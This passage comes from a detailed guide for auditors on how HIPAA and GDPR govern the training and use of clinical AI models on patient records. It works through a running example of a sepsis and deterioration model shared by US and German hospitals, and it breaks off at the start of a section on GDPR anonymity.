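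The auditor should therefore compare the date the supplier de-identified the data with the date the contract first allowed it. If the supplier ran its de-identification program in March and the hospital added a clause permitting de-identification in June, the March run was an unauthorised use, however well the program worked.

### Health data that HIPAA does not cover

Some health data in a clinical model may come from outside HIPAA's coverage or later leave it. HIPAA does not normally cover readings in a consumer app, but if a patient shows them to a US hospital and a nurse enters them in the record, the hospital's copy is PHI. If a patient has the hospital send records to an app the patient chose, the app's copy falls outside HIPAA unless the app company is working for the hospital. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that the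 amended Privacy Rule includes provisions on sharing records with apps, so these transfers may become more common.

Other US laws apply to the app company. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that promises not to share health data and then sells it to a model developer may violate the Act. The Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about breaches, including disclosures the users did not authorise. States also have their own rules, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which generally requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs. An auditor hired only to check HIPAA compliance should still mark such data on the map and tell the client that a different law governs it.

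HIPAA can also cover only part of an organisation. A university that runs a hospital may designate its health care components and become a "hybrid entity", in which most of HIPAA's requirements apply only to those components. If the hospital sends records to a computer science department outside the designated components, HIPAA treats this much like a disclosure to another company. The university must keep the designation in writing, so the auditor can check whether it covers the research servers.

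### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

GDPR assigns roles separately for each use of the data, so one company can be a processor for one use and a controller for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) explains the tests for each role. A processor must be a separate organisation from the controller and must follow the controller's instructions, though it may choose practical details such as the database software. The contract is evidence of who decides why and how to use the data, but what the parties actually do can outweigh it. A controller need not have access to the data, so the German hospital can be the controller of a database it has never been able to access.

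Two organisations are joint controllers if they both take part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing. They may decide together, or make separate, complementary decisions that are each necessary for the processing to happen. If the German hospital and the supplier designed a new sepsis alert together, chose the patients for it and both planned to use the results, they would probably be joint controllers. Article 26 would then require them to agree on who carries out which duties.

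Under Article 28(10) of GDPR, a processor that breaches the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. Without this provision, a supplier could train models for its own purposes and leave the hospital responsible. As a controller, the supplier needs its own legal basis for the training, which it may not have, and must itself inform patients and respond to their requests.

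The contract with a processor must meet Article 28(3), which requires, among other things, documented instructions, security, control over subcontractors, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. Alston & Bird report that the EDPB wants contracts to explain how the parties will meet each requirement, for example who will send which information to whom and when, rather than merely repeat the article. A contract for the deterioration model that says only "the processor shall act on documented instructions" is a warning sign, and the auditor should ask to see the instructions.

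The auditor can also use the Article 30 records to check roles. A controller's record must include its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad, and, where possible, deletion periods and a description of security. A processor's record is shorter and includes each controller it works for and the kinds of processing it does for them. GDPR exempts some smaller organisations, but not for regular, large-scale use of health data like this. The auditor compares both organisations' records with the data map. A data store that appears on the map but in neither record usually means that nobody has taken responsibility for it.

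### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, ruled on a similar arrangement in 2017. It decided the case under the Data Protection Act 1998, before GDPR applied, so the ruling is not a guide to current law. The Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, wanted an app called Streams to warn clinicians of acute kidney injury. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* reports that the hospital signed an agreement with Google UK Limited on 30 September 2015, under which the company's affiliate DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. DeepMind began using them on 18 November to test the app's clinical safety.

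The hospital argued that the testing was part of patients' "direct care", which would have implied their consent. The ICO disagreed, because someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a company to test an app with their records. It found that the hospital had told patients too little and had not shown that it needed to provide 1.6 million records. It also criticised the contract for not sufficiently limiting the data and the purpose, and was concerned that nobody had carried out a privacy impact assessment beforehand. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) points out that the ICO objected to the number of patients rather than the amount of data about each one. An auditor should therefore ask why both were necessary.

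The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to make changes. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had to establish a legal basis for the project, set out how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime. The hospital published the audit report in July 2018, but questions remained about the report's approach to confidentiality, and in *ICO Letter to NDG* (Denham, 2018) the Information Commissioner asked the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient data, for her views. A later claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*. That claim concerned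 misuse of private information, so the judgment did not overturn the ICO's findings.

The ICO concluded that the hospital was the controller and DeepMind its processor, although many people remember the case as one about a technology company taking patient data for its own use. A&O Shearman argues in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that DeepMind's involvement was largely a "red herring", because most of the criticisms would have applied if the hospital had built and tested the app alone. This is persuasive on transparency and legal basis, but less so on the contract, which would not have existed without a supplier. DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the 2015 agreement should have been much more detailed, and said that a fuller one replaced it in 2016. They also described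 AI-powered alerts as something Streams might offer later, so the case does not show how the ICO would have judged the training of a model.

### What the 12-month clause does to the supplier's role

In the running example, the supplier's contracts with both hospitals let it keep live data for 12 months "to improve the product". DeepMind's position did not depend on a clause like this. The wording leaves unclear whose product is meant and who is supposed to benefit.

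Under HIPAA, the supplier remains a business associate for the American data throughout. HIPAA has no equivalent of Article 28(10) that would change this, so the supplier's compliance depends on whether it acts within its permission. If it uses the store to find out why the US group's alerts have become less accurate, it is providing the service it was hired for. If it trains a new version to sell to other hospitals, that use must fit one of the exceptions. Data aggregation is unlikely to help, because the supplier has only one American customer and the German hospital is not a covered entity. Management and administration is a weak argument for the reasons above. De-identifying the data would avoid the problem, but the clause does not mention de-identification. The supplier also cannot count on keeping the data for the full 12 months, because if the US group ends the contract in month three,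 the duty to return or destroy PHI applies then.

Under GDPR, the same clause can make the supplier a controller. The supplier is still a processor when it keeps the German data to investigate faults on the hospital's instructions, but when it decides for itself to train the next version, it is choosing the purpose. It is then a controller even if the hospital agreed to this in the contract, because a company that pursues its own purpose with permission is an ordinary controller, and one that does so without permission is a controller under Article 28(10). A hospital that agreed has still disclosed patient data to another controller and must be able to justify that.

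| Use of the live data | HIPAA role, US patients | GDPR role, German patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring current patients | Business associate | Processor |
| Investigating faults for the hospital that sent the data | Business associate | Processor, if instructed |
| Training a new version for sale | Business associate, in breach unless HIPAA and the agreement both allow it | Controller |

To treat the hospital as a joint controller of the last use, the auditor would need evidence that it helped decide what the supplier would develop and how, such as minutes of a joint planning meeting. The hospital supplies the data and will receive the improved model, but benefit alone does not meet the EDPB's test. A US supplier may argue that GDPR does not apply to it as a controller. GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, but a lawyer would need to assess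 whether product training is sufficiently connected to such monitoring.

To find out which row applies, the auditor checks who opened the store and what they did with it. If the access logs show that only the support team used it, each time after a fault report from a hospital, the supplier can defend its role as a processor, although it should rewrite the clause. The logs may instead show that the product team copied all 12 months into a training run. If the supplier's Article 30 record lists it only as the German hospital's processor, the auditor can then issue a finding that the record is incomplete, provided that GDPR applies to the supplier as a controller. The American half of the run needs a separate finding under section 164.504(e) if the agreement did not permit that use.

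## Whether patient records may be used for training and for care

After establishing each organisation's role, the auditor must check that each use of the records has a legal ground. HIPAA forbids a covered entity to use or disclose PHI unless the Privacy Rule permits or requires it. GDPR requires a legal basis for any processing, and also prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Under both laws, the auditor has to assess training and care separately, because a legal ground for scoring a patient does not justify training on patient records. Scoring may help the patient being scored, whereas training uses the records of people who left the hospital years ago.

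### HIPAA's routes

Five routes in the Privacy Rule matter for a clinical model, and each should leave a document that the auditor can ask for.

| Route | Section of 45 CFR | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 164.506 | Description of the clinical service |
| Health care operations | 164.506 | Project plan, written before the records moved |
| Research with authorisation | 164.508 | Form signed by each patient |
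| Research with a waiver | 164.512(i) | Signed approval from a review board |
| Limited data set | 164.514(e) | Data use agreement |

If a supplier handles the records on the hospital's behalf, the auditor also needs to see the business associate agreement. A supplier that works only with de-identified data does not need this agreement.

Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing a patient's health care. The deterioration scores count as treatment because the system reads a patient's vital signs and pages that patient's nurse, so the hospital group does not have to ask patients for permission to produce them. Training is not treatment, because training on an old record does not contribute to the care of the person it describes.

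Health care operations are a covered entity's activities to run and improve its own services, including quality assessment. Under this heading, the US hospital group can use records of past admissions to test the model on its own wards before switching it on, and can check each month how many alerts were correct. Patients do not have to agree to this either. The rule does not require a particular form for recording the purpose, so the auditor looks for a project plan or committee minutes written at the time.

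For research, the hospital can ask each patient for a written authorisation. The form must describe the information, who may disclose it, who may receive it and the purpose. It also needs an expiry date or event, though a research form may say there is none. A hospital is unlikely to collect 300,000 signatures, and patients who sign may differ from those who do not, which can skew the model. If a supplier relies on authorisations, the auditor can draw a random sample of admissions and ask for the matching forms. A patient may revoke an authorisation, but this does not undo anything the hospital has already done in reliance on it.

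Most research on old records depends on a waiver instead. An institutional review board, which reviews the ethics of research, or a privacy board can waive authorisation if three conditions hold: the research poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and it could not practicably be done without the PHI. To accept that the risk is minimal, the board needs a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances that, with narrow exceptions, nobody will reuse the PHI for other purposes. These assurances make it harder for a supplier to use the same records for its next product.

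The auditor compares the approval with the export file. If the board approved the 320 variables and the hospital also sent the nursing notes, the waiver does not cover the notes. The waiver also does not cover data exported before it was signed. A letter that calls the study "exempt" is not a waiver. The federal rules on human-subjects research exempt some studies of existing records from ethics review, but HIPAA still requires an authorisation, a waiver or another permitted route.

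The rule also lets researchers read records without a waiver to plan a study, provided they take no PHI away. A supplier could use this provision to count suitable admissions, but not to download the records.

A limited data set may be used for research, public health or healthcare operations. It may keep dates and postcodes, and the dates help a deterioration model because the timing of each reading matters. The data use agreement must set out who may use the data, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact patients. The 320 variables could probably qualify if the hospital left out the nursing notes.

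### Quality improvement or research

Section 164.501 defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Quality improvement counts as health care operations only if obtaining such knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting studies. The classification matters because a hospital that calls its project quality improvement needs neither review board approval nor patients' signed authorization.

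Model development does not fit neatly into either operations or research. A hospital that builds a model to reduce deaths on its own wards works much as a research team does: it selects variables, fits parameters and tests the result on unseen admissions. The work can also be seen as operations, because hospitals have always studied their own results to treat patients better. Whether the hospital set out to produce something valid outside the hospital is a more useful test than whether the model has to generalise to new patients. The latter would turn almost all quality improvement into research, since every lesson from past patients is meant for future ones.

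Documents from the start of a project, such as a grant application, a study protocol or a plan to test the model elsewhere, are evidence of the project's purpose. An intention to publish is relevant but not conclusive, and the HHS office that oversees human-subjects research takes the same view. The purpose can also change. In its 2000 commentary on the original Privacy Rule, HHS advised hospitals to document the change if they decide to generalise the results of an internal study, and the auditor should ask to see this record.

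The supplier of a commercial model may argue that the model is a trade secret that adds nothing to general knowledge, so developing it is not research. Even if this is right, it does not make the work health care operations, because the rule defines those as activities of the covered entity related to its own functions. Building a product for other hospitals may therefore be neither research nor health care operations, and the supplier would then need patients' authorisations or de-identified data.

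### Payment for records, and *Dinerstein v. Google*

A hospital with a valid legal route for disclosing records can still violate HIPAA by taking payment for them. Section 164.502(a)(5)(ii) forbids a covered entity or business associate from selling PHI unless the patient's authorisation states that the disclosure involves payment. A sale includes any disclosure for which the hospital directly or indirectly receives something of value from the recipient, and HHS counts benefits in kind. For research, the hospital may charge only a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data. The auditor should read the commercial contract as well as the privacy documents, because a discount on the finished software or a share of the revenue may appear only in the contract.

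Matt Dinerstein sued the University of Chicago and Google in 2019 over the use of patient records to train models. He had been an inpatient at the university's hospital twice in 2015, and the university later gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical events. The university had removed names but left in dates of service and free-text notes. Dinerstein argued that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with location data from their phones. He also described the university's licence to use the resulting models as payment for the records.

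HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law, including a claim that the university had broken the promises in its privacy notice. The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, although it thought the argument about payment was plausible. In July 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, which was that federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google identified any patients or tried to, and the contract forbade Google from doing so. The court also rejected the argument that patients had lost money because they overpaid for their care or because their records had commercial value.

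The appeal court never decided whether the transfer complied with HIPAA, so a supplier cannot cite Dinerstein as approval of a similar arrangement. OCR can open an investigation even if no patient was harmed. An auditor should closely examine any deal that combines a free licence with records containing dates and free text.

### GDPR's two requirements

GDPR requires a legal basis under Article 6 for every use of personal data. Health data also requires an exception under Article 9. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in December 2023 that the exception for health care does not replace the legal basis. Auditors often find only one of the two in a controller's records, usually the legal basis.

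The German hospital should have little difficulty justifying the use of patient records to produce the scores. Its legal basis is probably its contract with the patient or, if it is public, its public task. Article 9(2)(h) permits processing that is necessary for diagnosis or treatment, under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. *Digital Omnibus Package* (Kaufmann and Eisenmenger, 2026) reports that some authorities already accept the use of AI as necessary for care under this exception. The auditor should still ask why the hospital considers the system necessary, because a system that nobody uses does not meet this condition.

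Four exceptions come up for training:

- Article 9(2)(a), explicit consent, which must be specific and freely given and which patients can withdraw.
- Article 9(2)(h), which also covers the management of health care services and may support a hospital's internal quality work. It is a poor fit for a supplier's product.
- Article 9(2)(i), public interest in public health, including the quality and safety of care and medical devices. It requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot simply assert that its product is in the public interest.
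- Article 9(2)(j), scientific research, which also requires a basis in EU or national law.

The hospital collected the records for care, so using them for training must also comply with GDPR's purpose limitation principle. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, including the link between them, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for patients. GDPR treats research as compatible if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. These include data minimisation, using pseudonymised data where they are sufficient for the research and data that no longer identify anyone where the research allows it. A controller that shows compatibility still needs an exception under Article 9.

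Under GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, research includes technological development and privately funded work, so a supplier's work can count as research. The supplier should be able to show a protocol, a research question, ethical review where required and some plan to report the results. A contract clause that allows it to keep data "to improve the product" is not evidence of any of these.

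### Germany's Health Data Use Act

Because several exceptions depend on national law, the same training project may be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. Germany's Health Data Use Act, the *Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz*, took effect on 26 March 2024. Section 6 of the Act, as passed, lets health care facilities reuse the treatment data they already hold for quality assurance, medical research and statistics, without asking patients for consent. The facilities must pseudonymise the data, anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows, control access, and inform the public about the projects.

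The Act gives much less freedom to share personal data. Under section 6, a facility generally may not pass the data to a third party unless the patient has consented or another law allows it. A limited exception covers publicly funded groups of health care facilities, subject to further conditions. Under GDPR, a processor is not a third party, so the German hospital could run its own research project and hire the supplier to do the computing on its instructions. But a supplier that trains a model it will own and sell is pursuing its own purpose, so the hospital cannot rely on section 6 alone to give it the records.

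The auditor must also check when the hospital used the records, because before March 2024 it needed consent, the research provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, or a rule in its state's hospital law. The state law is still worth reading for later use because it may impose other duties on the hospital.

### Legitimate interest and unlawfully trained models

Companies that develop AI often choose legitimate interest, under GDPR Article 6(1)(f), as their legal basis. Public authorities cannot use it for their public tasks, so it may be unavailable to public hospitals. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives regulators three steps for assessing such a claim for an AI model.

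The controller first identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. "Detecting deterioration earlier on surgical wards" would meet this standard better than "improving the product". Next, the controller must show that the processing is necessary. The claim fails if a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, or if a less intrusive method would work as well. The regulator should pay particular attention to the amount of data, so the supplier ought to be able to explain why it used 400,000 admissions rather than 40,000.

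The last step weighs the supplier's interest against the interests of the patients. The factors the EDPB lists include the nature of the data, the scale of processing, the possible consequences, what people could reasonably expect, and benefits such as better access to health care. If a model also processes personal data when it is used, the regulator should consider the risks to people in the training data separately from the risks to people whose data are processed during use. This matters for the deterioration model because the benefits go mainly to current patients, while former patients bear the risk that the model reveals something about them. Extra safeguards can help the supplier's case, but measures that GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

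A controller should make and document this assessment before processing begins. Even a good assessment satisfies only Article 6. The opinion expressly leaves out Article 9, but it repeats a Court of Justice ruling on datasets that mix sensitive and other data. If a controller collects such data together and cannot separate them at collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 ban. A supplier therefore gains little by arguing that some of its 320 variables, such as the time of admission, are not health data.

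According to the opinion, a regulator may respond to unlawful training by imposing a fine, temporarily restricting the processing, or ordering the controller to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, where this is proportionate. For the deterioration model, a regulator could order the deletion of the German records, but nobody can delete the German part of the parameters. Retraining on the American admissions alone would be an obvious alternative, and the EDPB lists retraining among the remedies to consider. The auditor should therefore check whether the supplier kept the code and separate files needed for retraining.

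The original fault may also make the daily use of the model unlawful. If the model retains personal data and the controller that trained it also operates it, regulators decide case by case how far the fault affects its operation. If a different controller deploys such a model, regulators consider whether that controller first made appropriate checks, for example on the source of the data and on any earlier ruling by a regulator or court. A hospital that buys a model cannot rely entirely on the supplier's declaration of conformity under the EU's AI Act, because the EDPB does not regard it as conclusive. The German hospital would find it particularly hard to claim ignorance, since it supplied 100,000 of the admissions itself.

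If the model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the earlier breach in training should not affect its operation. When the hospital feeds live data into an anonymous model, GDPR applies to those data, but the breach in training does not make processing them unlawful. The supplier has to prove that the model is anonymous and can still face a penalty for the training. National law can be stricter. For example, the opinion notes that Italy's data protection code forbids using data processed in breach of the rules.

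HIPAA has no provision specific to a model trained on PHI without permission, so an auditor of American records should report the unauthorised use or disclosure but not assume that the model must be destroyed.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will add another way to train models on European records. Its rules on "secondary use" cover reusing health data for purposes other than the patient's own care. Permitted purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, such as those in medical devices and AI systems, as part of health-related scientific research. Prohibited purposes include advertising and decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance.

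A developer will apply to a health data access body, a public authority in a member state, and explain what data it needs and why. If the body approves, it issues a data permit that sets out the data, purpose and duration. Developers receive anonymised data unless they can show that it would not be enough, in which case they may get pseudonymised data. Hospitals and other data holders must then provide the data the permit covers.

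The developer will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs access, and may download only non-personal data. A developer could therefore remove a trained model only if the model contained no personal data, so the tests for traces of patients will matter here too. The permit does not replace GDPR, and the developer will still need its own legal basis under Article 6.

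Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice later. An opt-out does not affect permits that the authority has already issued. Member states may allow some public bodies to use the data despite an opt-out, for certain important public purposes and under strict conditions.

The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its provisions on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data and from 26 March 2031 for some others, including genomic data. As of December 2026, a developer cannot cite these provisions to justify training. An auditor who finds "European Health Data Space" in the legal-basis column of a supplier's records can treat the entry as an error and ask what legal basis the supplier relied on.

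### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Suppliers cite these changes even though they are still only a proposal, and it is easy to overestimate what they would permit.

The Commission's text had two main provisions on AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. A new Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in Article 9(5), would create an exception for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger explain that Article 88c would help a controller only with the first of the three steps, establishing a legitimate interest. The controller would still have to show necessity and weigh the interests.

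In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, considered Article 88c unnecessary because controllers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They welcomed the idea of an exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data but wanted changes. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these included a clearer scope and a clearer relationship with the AI Act. If Article 88c went ahead, they also wanted it to spell out the duties to assess legitimate interest, handle objections and inform people.

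In April, the member states' governments rejected Article 88c in their latest draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, when the Council adopted its position, the provision had returned as Article 88 bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new text, which would allow controllers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. It would also require safeguards and a right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The separate exception for sensitive data would apply only to data left incidentally in a training set, which the controller would have to delete on finding them. If deletion were technically impossible, the controller would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

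Supporters say developers need legal certainty. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions. Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the work in the European Parliament, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it permits the use of data (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

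The privacy group noyb takes the opposite view. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the Council's text would make nearly any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", mainly to the benefit of large American companies that have collected data for decades, and that the new safeguards merely repeat existing duties. The point about safeguards is largely fair, but the broader claim is harder to accept because, as Cornelißen notes, the controller would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights under Article 6(1)(f). Several governments had a different objection. Latvia warned the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology would undermine GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

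Accounts of the final vote differ. The noyb article names Germany among the supporters, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. A vote against would not necessarily mean that Germany was defending stricter data protection, since it had also proposed exempting certain companies from GDPR altogether.

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Ströbele Romero reports that Salla and Marina Kaljurand, who share responsibility for the file, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Kaljurand opposes several of the changes and has ruled out compromises on data protection, so the negotiations may take some time.

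#### Why the exception would not cover a clinical model

The exception for incidental data addresses a problem for developers of general AI systems. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on public web pages, and on one of them a person mentions having diabetes. The company does not need this fact and may not know it has it, but Article 9 still applies. The proposed exception would let the company continue if it had tried to avoid such data and removed what it found.

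The developers of the deterioration model chose health data, such as potassium results, as variables. Under the proposed conditions, the supplier would have to delete these results and nearly everything else, leaving too little data to train the model. In February, Kaufmann and Eisenmenger still thought it unclear whether the exception could cover a model built deliberately from health data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from the same month, states in a recital that the exception should not apply where sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, and that the controller must then use one of the existing exceptions in Article 9(2)(a) to (j). A recital is not binding, but the condition that companies remove sensitive data leads to the same result.

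The exception might help with sensitive remarks that remain in the nursing notes, such as one about the depression of a patient's daughter, but the supplier would still have to take measures to keep them out. The proposed changes on research could matter more for deliberate training on patient records. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council supports a principles-based definition of scientific research and some exemptions for it. The February draft would have judged research by its objective characteristics and not only by what the controller calls it, so a supplier could not have made product development count as research just by renaming it.

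### The 300,000 American admissions

For the US hospital group, the auditor starts with the live scores. The group uses them to treat current patients, the supplier works under a business associate agreement, and the contract describes the service. The auditor records no finding on the legal ground for this use.

The use of records for training takes more work to audit. Suppose the group's file contains a project plan to "reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care", a waiver from its review board, and a licence contract. The plan supports classifying the group's own testing as health care operations, but not the development of a product for other hospitals. The supplier's sales presentation from the same month shows that such a product was always the intention, so the auditor next checks whether the waiver covers it.

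The waiver authorises the release of structured data to the supplier for a study of early warning scores. The board signed it two weeks before the export, so the date is in order. The waiver's description of the PHI does not include nursing notes, but the export file contains them. Unless the group has another ground for sending the notes, the auditor can record a finding under section 164.512(i) that the group disclosed them without a valid waiver. The auditor still has to check that the 320 variables were used for the research the board approved. If the supplier wrote no protocol and reported no results, the work may not have been a study.

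The licence contract gives the group a 30% discount "in consideration of the data provided". The discount is a benefit in exchange for PHI and exceeds the cost of preparing the files, so the auditor should report a prohibited sale unless the patients authorised it or another exception applies. If the supplier gave all early customers the same discount, whether or not they provided data, it would be much harder to treat as payment.

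Whether the supplier may retrain on the 12-month store needs a separate decision. The waiver covered only past admissions for one study, and the written assurances against reuse prevent the supplier from applying it to new patients and new model versions.

### The 100,000 German admissions

The German hospital can also justify scoring patients during care, based on its treatment contract or public task under Article 6 of the GDPR and the health care exception in Article 9(2)(h). The auditor checks that the hospital's records name a ground under each article and that clinicians bound by professional secrecy are responsible for the use.

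Suppose the hospital sent the admission records for training in September 2023, and its record of processing lists only "legitimate interest". The auditor can record a finding immediately, because the entry contains no exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The hospital cannot defend the transfer by arguing that the Health Data Use Act permits research without consent, because the Act did not exist then. Even now, section 6 of the Act would not by itself allow the hospital to give the records to a supplier developing its own product.

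The hospital might still have a valid ground that it did not record. Many German university hospitals ask patients to sign a broad consent to medical research. If this hospital did so, the auditor draws a sample of admissions, looks for the signed forms and checks whether they cover commercial companies and transfers to the United States. A transfer to the United States also needs a separate safeguard under Chapter V of GDPR, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. Without consent, the hospital would have to identify a research provision in force in 2023, show that the provision covered disclosure to a company, and document the safeguards the hospital applied.

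If the hospital cannot do this, the finding concerns its disclosure of the records, whether or not GDPR applies to the American supplier. Whether the hospital may keep using the model is a separate question. The hospital knew where the data came from, so if the model retains personal data, a regulator would want to see how the hospital concluded that it could continue using the model.

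## Testing whether training data is de-identified or anonymous

A supplier without a legal ground for using patient records may argue that it does not need one because the data are de-identified under HIPAA or anonymous under GDPR. The auditor has to test the data against each law separately rather than rely on the contract's description.

### Safe Harbor

Section 164.514(b) of the Privacy Rule gives two methods for de-identifying data. One of them, Safe Harbor, is a checklist with an extra condition. The organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier, both for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

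1. names
2. places smaller than a state, including street, city, county and ZIP code, though the first three digits of the ZIP code may sometimes stay
3. every part of a date relating to the person except the year, and all ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan beneficiary numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
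12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

HHS also counts parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The names of doctors and nurses may stay in the data. Safe Harbor makes no exception for free text, so a file with one patient's surname in one nursing note does not meet it.

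The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Otherwise the organisation must change them to 000. HHS lists 17 areas that had 20,000 or fewer people in the 2000 census, but it expects organisations to use current figures. An auditor who finds exactly those 17 in the supplier's program may want to ask whether anyone has checked the list since.

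Dates are the most difficult identifiers to handle for a deterioration model, because even the date of a laboratory test counts as one. The supplier can replace the dates with the number of hours since admission and keep only the year. The ban on identifiers covers anything more specific than the year, which seems to include the clock time of admission, one of the supplier's variables. Very old patients need a separate check. An organisation may group them as "90 or older", but a birth year of 1930 beside an admission year of 2024 still reveals an age of about 94.

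Suppliers often replace medical record numbers with a hash, a fixed-length string of characters computed from the number. Without a secret key, the hash is still an identifier, because a recipient can hash every possible record number and look for matches. The auditor can run a few known record numbers through common hash functions and search the file for the results. A random code is safer, and the hospital may use one to find the patient again later if it uses the code for nothing else and does not disclose how to trace it back to the patient.

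The extra condition is that the covered entity must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge and gives four examples:

- The record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The researcher who will receive the data has a relative in it and would recognise the relative's operations.
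- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the press covered it.
- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a way to identify the patients.

Knowing that researchers have published re-identification methods does not count as actual knowledge. The condition depends on what the hospital knew, so the auditor looks for evidence in emails, incident reports and earlier reviews. If the auditor identifies an American patient in the file and tells the hospital group, the group has actual knowledge from that day.

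### Expert Determination

The other method, Expert Determination, lets an organisation keep some of the 18 identifiers. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific knowledge must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. That person must also document the methods and results.

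The rule does not require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate. HHS explains that OCR would look at the expert's training and experience, including experience of de-identifying health data. OCR also does not set a numerical threshold for a "very small" risk. An auditor can therefore reject a report for failing to justify its threshold, but not because the threshold looks high.

| The report should state | What the auditor checks |
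|---|---|
| Assumed recipient | Whether the companies and staff who now hold the data are the ones the expert had in mind |
| Outside data considered | Whether the expert looked at sources this recipient could obtain or already has |
| Method | Whether repeating the calculation on the delivered file gives the same result |
| Threshold | What level of risk the expert accepted, and why it suits this recipient |
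| Expiry | Whether the organisation sent more data after that date |

The description of the recipient is the part of the expert's report most likely to go out of date. If the expert assumed that ten data scientists at the supplier would use the file on a locked server, and the supplier then gave a copy to a university, the report does not cover the university. The recipient's other data also matter. The supplier of the deterioration model receives live, identifiable patient data from the same hospitals, so an expert who considered only public sources missed the most obvious source.

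HHS describes three conditions for linking a record to a name: the record must stand out from others, a source with names must exist, and there must be a way to match the two. Whether a record stands out depends on the details left in the file. The combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. The cost of obtaining a source with names also matters. When HHS wrote its guidance, a copy of the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin.

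An expert's determination does not need an expiry date, but many experts set one because technology and public data change. Data the hospital sent before that date do not become PHI again when it passes, but later deliveries need a new expert review. Monthly deliveries can also reveal more in combination than any single file does. If one file has exact ages and broad regions, and another has broad ages and exact regions, a recipient who can match their rows learns each patient's exact age and region. An expert's report on the 300,000 American admissions does not by itself cover the supplier's 12-month store, which grows every day.

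### GDPR's test for anonymous data

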